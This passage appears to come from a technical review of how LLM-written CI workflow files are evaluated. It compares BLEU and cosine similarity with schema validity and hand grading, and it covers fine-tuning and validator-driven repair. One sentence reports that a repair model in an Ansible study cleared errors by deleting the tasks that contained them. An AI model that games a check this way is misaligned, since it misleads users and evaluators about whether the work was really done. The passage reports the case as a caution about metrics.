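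The earlier study *Can LLMs Write CI?* (Ghaleb and Rathnayake, 2025) tested six models on GitHub Actions and scored them only by similarity. By that measure, GPT-4o came first, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Ghaleb and Rathnayake read 90 of GPT-4o's files and warned that missing steps and wrong details could stop files from working, but they did not measure how many were valid.

In the newer study, GPT-4o again has the highest similarity on GitHub Actions, at 0.675, but only 17.2% of its files fit the schema. GPT-4.1 has the second-highest similarity, and 94.8% of its files fit. The 0.675 is not directly comparable with the earlier study's figure, because it came from embeddings and the earlier one came from word frequencies.

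### Correct fragments that fail the schema

Much of this gap comes from the study's setup. Documentation often illustrates one key at a time, so many references are fragments, such as a `permissions` block on its own. The prompt asks for a minimal, valid file with nothing unnecessary, which could reasonably mean either a fragment or a complete workflow. GPT-4o returned a fragment for 80% of the GitHub Actions requests, while GPT-4.1 did so for 2% and otherwise wrote complete workflows.

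The GitHub Actions workflow schema comes from SchemaStore, a public collection of schemas, and requires both `on` and `jobs` at the top level. A correct `permissions` block on its own has neither, so it fails validation.

On GitHub Actions, 20% of GPT-4o's outputs were complete files and 17.2% fit the schema. If none of the fragments fit, about 86% of the complete files were valid. On the other three services, where GPT-4o wrote almost no fragments, between 84% and 92% of its files were valid. GPT-4o could write valid files, but on GitHub Actions it usually wrote only fragments.

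Ghaleb avoided the services' own validators because they require complete files and would not distinguish an incomplete file from an incorrect one. The GitHub Actions schema has the same problem.

Suppose the request is to let a workflow read the code and write to issues, and the reference is only the `permissions` block from the file above. Of four models, two return just the block and two return the complete workflow. In each pair, one model writes `issues: read`, so the run can't write to issues. The BLEU scores in the table are computed on text split on whitespace.

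| Output | BLEU | Fits the schema | Right permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block only | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| Block only, with `issues: read` | 0.67 | No | No |
| Complete workflow | 0.19 | Yes | Yes |
| Complete workflow, with `issues: read` | 0.13 | Yes | No |

A wrong fragment gets more than three times the BLEU score of a correct, working file, because the complete workflow's extra lines match nothing in the reference and lower its precision. The schema check separates the complete files from the fragments but doesn't catch the mistake, since `read` and `write` are both legal values, so neither measure checks what the request was about.

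Very short references are an even bigger problem for BLEU. One reference in the benchmark is the single line `permissions: {}`, which removes all permissions. It has only two tokens when split on whitespace, so without smoothing even a perfect copy would score zero or have no score.

Whether a fragment is a good answer depends on how the user plans to use it. If someone starting a new project saved it as a workflow file, nothing would run, but someone editing an existing workflow would want only the missing block. An evaluator could handle the second case by inserting each fragment into a complete template and validating the result.

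### Reading 385 files by hand

To find what was wrong with the outputs, a researcher with CI experience compared 385 of them with the request and the reference. An output counted as usable if it expressed the documented behaviour and would run unchanged or after trivial edits. Where the reference was only a fragment, the researcher checked whether the output expressed the right idea rather than whether it matched the fragment.

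By this standard, 41.3% of the outputs were usable, 31.7% needed a substantial correction, and 27.0% were unusable. A second researcher independently graded 77 of the files and gave the same verdict on 66. Both researchers judged the files by reading them, so they may have missed faults that appear only during a run.

The researchers recorded 560 separate issues:

| Type of issue | Share of issues |
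|---|---|
| Misinterpretation, such as a wrong value or a misread task | 36.1% |
| Omission of a key or step | 24.1% |
| Problem with the reference | 13.4% |
| Unrequested additions | 13.0% |
| Invalid output (broken YAML, schema errors, another service's syntax) | 12.9% |
| Harmless differences, such as a renamed job | 0.5% |

In one case of misinterpretation, the request was to run a job in a container with a Redis database beside it as a service. CodeLlama-13B wrote `container: redis`, which runs the job itself inside the Redis container. The schema allows any container there, but the standard Redis container doesn't include npm, the program the job uses to run its tests.

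A file can also be valid while omitting something the task requires. Llama3.1-8B had to register a test-coverage report with GitLab CI, but its file only listed the report among the ordinary files to save. GitLab would store the report without treating it as a coverage report.

A schema check can find the third kind of mistake. The request was for the CircleCI format version, and the reference is `version: 2.1`. CodeGemma-7B instead returned a job with GitHub's `runs-on` key and checkout action.

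The schema check misses at least half of the failures. Since 70.8% of outputs fit the schema but only 41.3% were usable, at least 29.5% fit it without being usable, which is half of the 58.7% that weren't usable. The true share is probably higher, because some usable outputs were fragments that don't fit the schema. This assumes that the sample resembles the full set, which is reasonable because the sample has about the same number of files from each model and covers the four services in proportion.

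The check also rejects good answers. About 29% of all outputs fail it, which would be about 112 of the 385 files. But the researchers recorded only about 72 invalidity issues, so they found nothing invalid in at least 40 of those files. Most of these 40 or more files were probably sensible fragments.

The results for each service show how differently the measures behave:

| Service | Cosine similarity | Fits the schema | Judged usable |
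|---|---|---|---|
| Travis CI | 0.640 | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| GitHub Actions | 0.641 | 66.6% | 53.0% |
| GitLab CI | 0.586 | 73.0% | 27.1% |
| CircleCI | 0.550 | 56.3% | 26.7% |

GitLab CI files are valid under their schema more often than GitHub Actions files, but they are about half as likely to be usable. Models often wrote a plausible general-purpose GitLab file that ignored the specific key requested. For example, they set up a cache without the setting that ties it to the contents of certain files. Cosine similarity matches usability better here, since GitLab CI and CircleCI score well below the other two. With only four services, this match could be partly luck.

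Schema checks are likely to catch a smaller share of failures as models improve. Invalid output made up 12.8% of the issues for the smallest open models and 7.7% for the largest. The larger models' mistakes were more often valid files that did the wrong thing or included something the user hadn't requested. The share of usable files rose from 34.7% for the smallest models to 46.9% for the largest, while average cosine similarity rose only from about 0.59 to 0.62.

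### Disagreements about how much to write

For 852 requests, the best model had a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 and the worst had 0.35 or less. Ghaleb and a colleague randomly sampled 86 of these requests and looked for the main cause of each gap.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| One output was as complete as the reference and the other wasn't | 51 (59%) |
| The low-scoring output was broken | 18 (21%) |
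| The reference wasn't a CI file | 15 (17%) |
| Both outputs were valid, or the request allowed several answers | 2 (2%) |

In the `permissions: {}` case, GPT-4o returned only that line and scored close to 1. CodeLlama-7B and CodeLlama-34B put the same line in a complete workflow and scored close to 0. The outputs differed only in how much of the file they included.

The broken outputs were real failures. For one Travis CI request, the losing output was only the words "Here is a minimal", with no YAML. In some CircleCI cases, it was unclear whether the output was broken or the reference was bad, but even if every doubtful case was a real failure, the share of real failures would be at most 37%.

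Most of the references that aren't CI files come from CircleCI's instructions for companies that run their own CircleCI server, which include Kubernetes files and other installation settings. Models asked for a CircleCI configuration wrote one and lost points because the reference was an installation file. Unlike the SQL references described earlier, which were wrong, most of Doc2CI's faulty references are correct documentation that wasn't written to be a reference answer.

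A few requests also have more than one reference. For example, a passage in GitHub's documentation explains how a workflow can pass secrets, such as passwords, to another workflow, and gives one example that passes all of them and another that passes only one. The study scores each output against its own reference, but the models always give the same answer to the same request, so a model that reproduces one example exactly can't match the other.

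The 86 cases show what causes the largest gaps, but not how often smaller gaps have the same cause. Still, whether a model tends to write short or complete files evidently has a large effect on its similarity score. This tendency helped GPT-4o on GitHub Actions but hurt it on CircleCI, where it wrote complete files and ranked ninth of 16 on similarity, even though most of those files fit the schema.

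### References taken from real projects

Similarity scores agree better with human judgement when the reference is a real, complete answer. In *FLOWSTEP*, Huang, Lin and Kashiwa (2026) had models write the next step of real GitHub workflows, given the file so far and usually the step's name. The reference was the step the project's developers had written.

The study sampled 350 generated commands that did not exactly match the developers' own. The commands came from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two people rated each command as correct, almost correct or incorrect. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.514 for BLEU and 0.692 for ROUGE-L. Five language models also acted as judges, and the best reached 0.703, only slightly above ROUGE-L.

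BLEU's result is weaker partly because the commands are short. In one example, the developer wrote `pip3 install mythx-cli` and the model wrote `pip install mythx-cli`, which does the same thing on many machines. The commands share two of their three tokens and one adjacent pair, but no three-token sequence, so BLEU without smoothing is 0, while ROUGE-L is 0.67.

These correlations are probably lower than they would be over all the commands, because the sample leaves out exact matches, which every score gets right. On the other hand, nobody ran the commands. The raters judged whether each one did the same thing as the developer's, so a good command with a different purpose would count as incorrect.

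For whole workflows from real projects, resemblance can be much less informative. *AutoPipelineAI* (Aboelfotoh, Hemdan and colleagues, 2026) generated test workflows for Peewee, a Python database library. It used ChatGPT to estimate the share of the original workflow's components that each output contained, and also checked each output against seven of the project's requirements, counting a partly met requirement as half.

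| Model | Components in common with the original | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2-1 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.84 | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 50% |

The two models whose files had the most components in common with the reference met the fewest requirements. One project with seven requirements is far too little to rank the models. But the requirements include the name of a test database and the options in a test command, which are a tiny part of the file, yet the tests can't run without them.

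### Training a model on the references

Ghaleb also trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the references in Doc2CI. Ghaleb split the dataset into five parts and, for each part, trained a copy of the model on the other four and tested it on the part left out, so no copy saw its test requests in training. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter version.

| Version | Cosine similarity | Exact match | Parses | Fits the schema |
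|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.627 | 1.9% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 0.779 | 17.3% | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned, then one round of repair | 0.727 | 8.1% | 98.6% | 87.9% |

Fine-tuning made the generated files more similar to the references but less likely to fit the schema. The fine-tuned model's cosine similarity of 0.779 is the highest of any model in the study, and its exact matches rose ninefold. After fine-tuning, 995 files that had fit the schema no longer did, and only 189 went from invalid to valid. In the version with 7 billion parameters, cosine similarity also rose, from 0.575 to 0.723, while schema validity fell from 80.3% to 54.6%.

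The model had learned to write fragments. Schema validity fell from 70.2% to 22.0% on GitHub Actions, where references often lack `on` and `jobs`, but only from 91.4% to 86.8% on Travis CI, whose short examples usually fit the schema. The harm therefore came mainly from the references, not from fine-tuning itself. GitHub Actions still had the higher cosine similarity after training, 0.836 compared with 0.818 for Travis CI.

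The lower parse rate may have the same cause. An output passes only if it loads as a mapping, so a list fragment, such as two steps without their parent key, fails even if it is valid YAML.

The repair round is further evidence that some references break the schema. It changes only files that failed the schema, yet it reduced exact matches from 17.3% to 8.1%. More than half of the outputs that exactly matched the documentation must therefore have failed the schema.

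Fine-tuning may not have made the model worse at choosing the right keys. The rise in exact matches suggests that the model learned some of each service's conventions, and a user who wanted a fragment might prefer its output after fine-tuning. The hand-graded sample includes none of the fine-tuned model's outputs, so nobody has measured whether they are more often usable.

A similarity score can mislead anyone who uses it to train a model, choose between versions of it or tune a prompt, because it rewards whatever the references have in common, including what they leave out. Choosing between versions of the Ansible Wisdom models by BLEU was less risky because those references were whole tasks. Here the references were fragments, and choosing by cosine score alone would have meant picking a model whose files were 24 points less likely to fit the schema.

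Using complete files as references would remove much of the conflict. Until then, an evaluator can report schema validity alongside similarity during training and reject any version that improves one score but lowers the other.

### Repair from validator messages

Ghaleb's second method needs no training. When an output fails the schema, the validator's error message goes back to the model, which gets one chance to correct the file.

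This fixed 423 of the original 32-billion-parameter model's 631 invalid files and raised schema validity from 81.0% to 93.7%, with almost no effect on similarity. The smaller model fixed 312 of its 655 invalid files and rose from 80.3% to 89.7%. The method can't make a valid file invalid, because it doesn't change valid files.

One round was often enough because many of the faults were missing or misplaced keys that could be identified from the message. If a workflow lacks `on`, the missing key's name is in the message, and the model only has to add it. On GitHub Actions, repair raised the original model's schema validity from 70.2% to 93.9%.

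Repairing the fine-tuned model's files raised schema validity from 56.7% to 87.9%, but average cosine similarity fell by 0.052. Only about 43% of the files went through repair, so the loss averaged about 0.12 per repaired file. Adding the missing parts made the files valid but moved them further from the reference fragments. Fine-tuning plus repair still beat the original model on both measures, but repairing the original model's files directly gave the highest schema validity.

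The schema rate after repair doesn't show how many files do what the user wanted. A model can make a `permissions` fragment valid by adding any trigger and any job, even ones that don't suit the project. Fu and colleagues found a worse case in Ansible, where a repair model removed errors by deleting the tasks that contained them. The hand-graded sample has no repaired files, so the size of the problem in Doc2CI is unknown.

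Jouini's Terraform experiment gives some idea, because it also checked whether each file met the request. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 186 tasks before and after the retries, with access to documentation in both cases.

| Outcome | One attempt | With retries |
|---|---|---|
| Failed validation | 27 | 8 |
| Failed at the planning stage | 19 | 7 |
| Planned, but didn't meet the specification | 9 | 14 |
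| Passed everything | 131 | 157 |

The retries got 31 more files past the first two checks. The number that passed every check rose by 26, and the number that failed the specification rose by five. Most of the repaired files therefore met the specification, but an evaluator who stopped at the planning stage would have counted all 31 as successes.

Later retries help less. In Jouini's test, 83% of tasks passed within two attempts, and 16% used all four. Palavalli and Santolucito (2024), in *Using a Feedback Loop for LLM-based Infrastructure as Code Generation*, also found that each round helped less than the one before, until further rounds had no effect.

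The content of the error message helps explain where repair stops working. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the smallest model Jouini tested, still failed 69 tasks after its retries, and in 27 of them the main fault was an invented argument. A message about a missing `on` key contains the answer, but Terraform's message about an invented argument only identifies it as unexpected, so the model has to find the correct name elsewhere, such as in the documentation.
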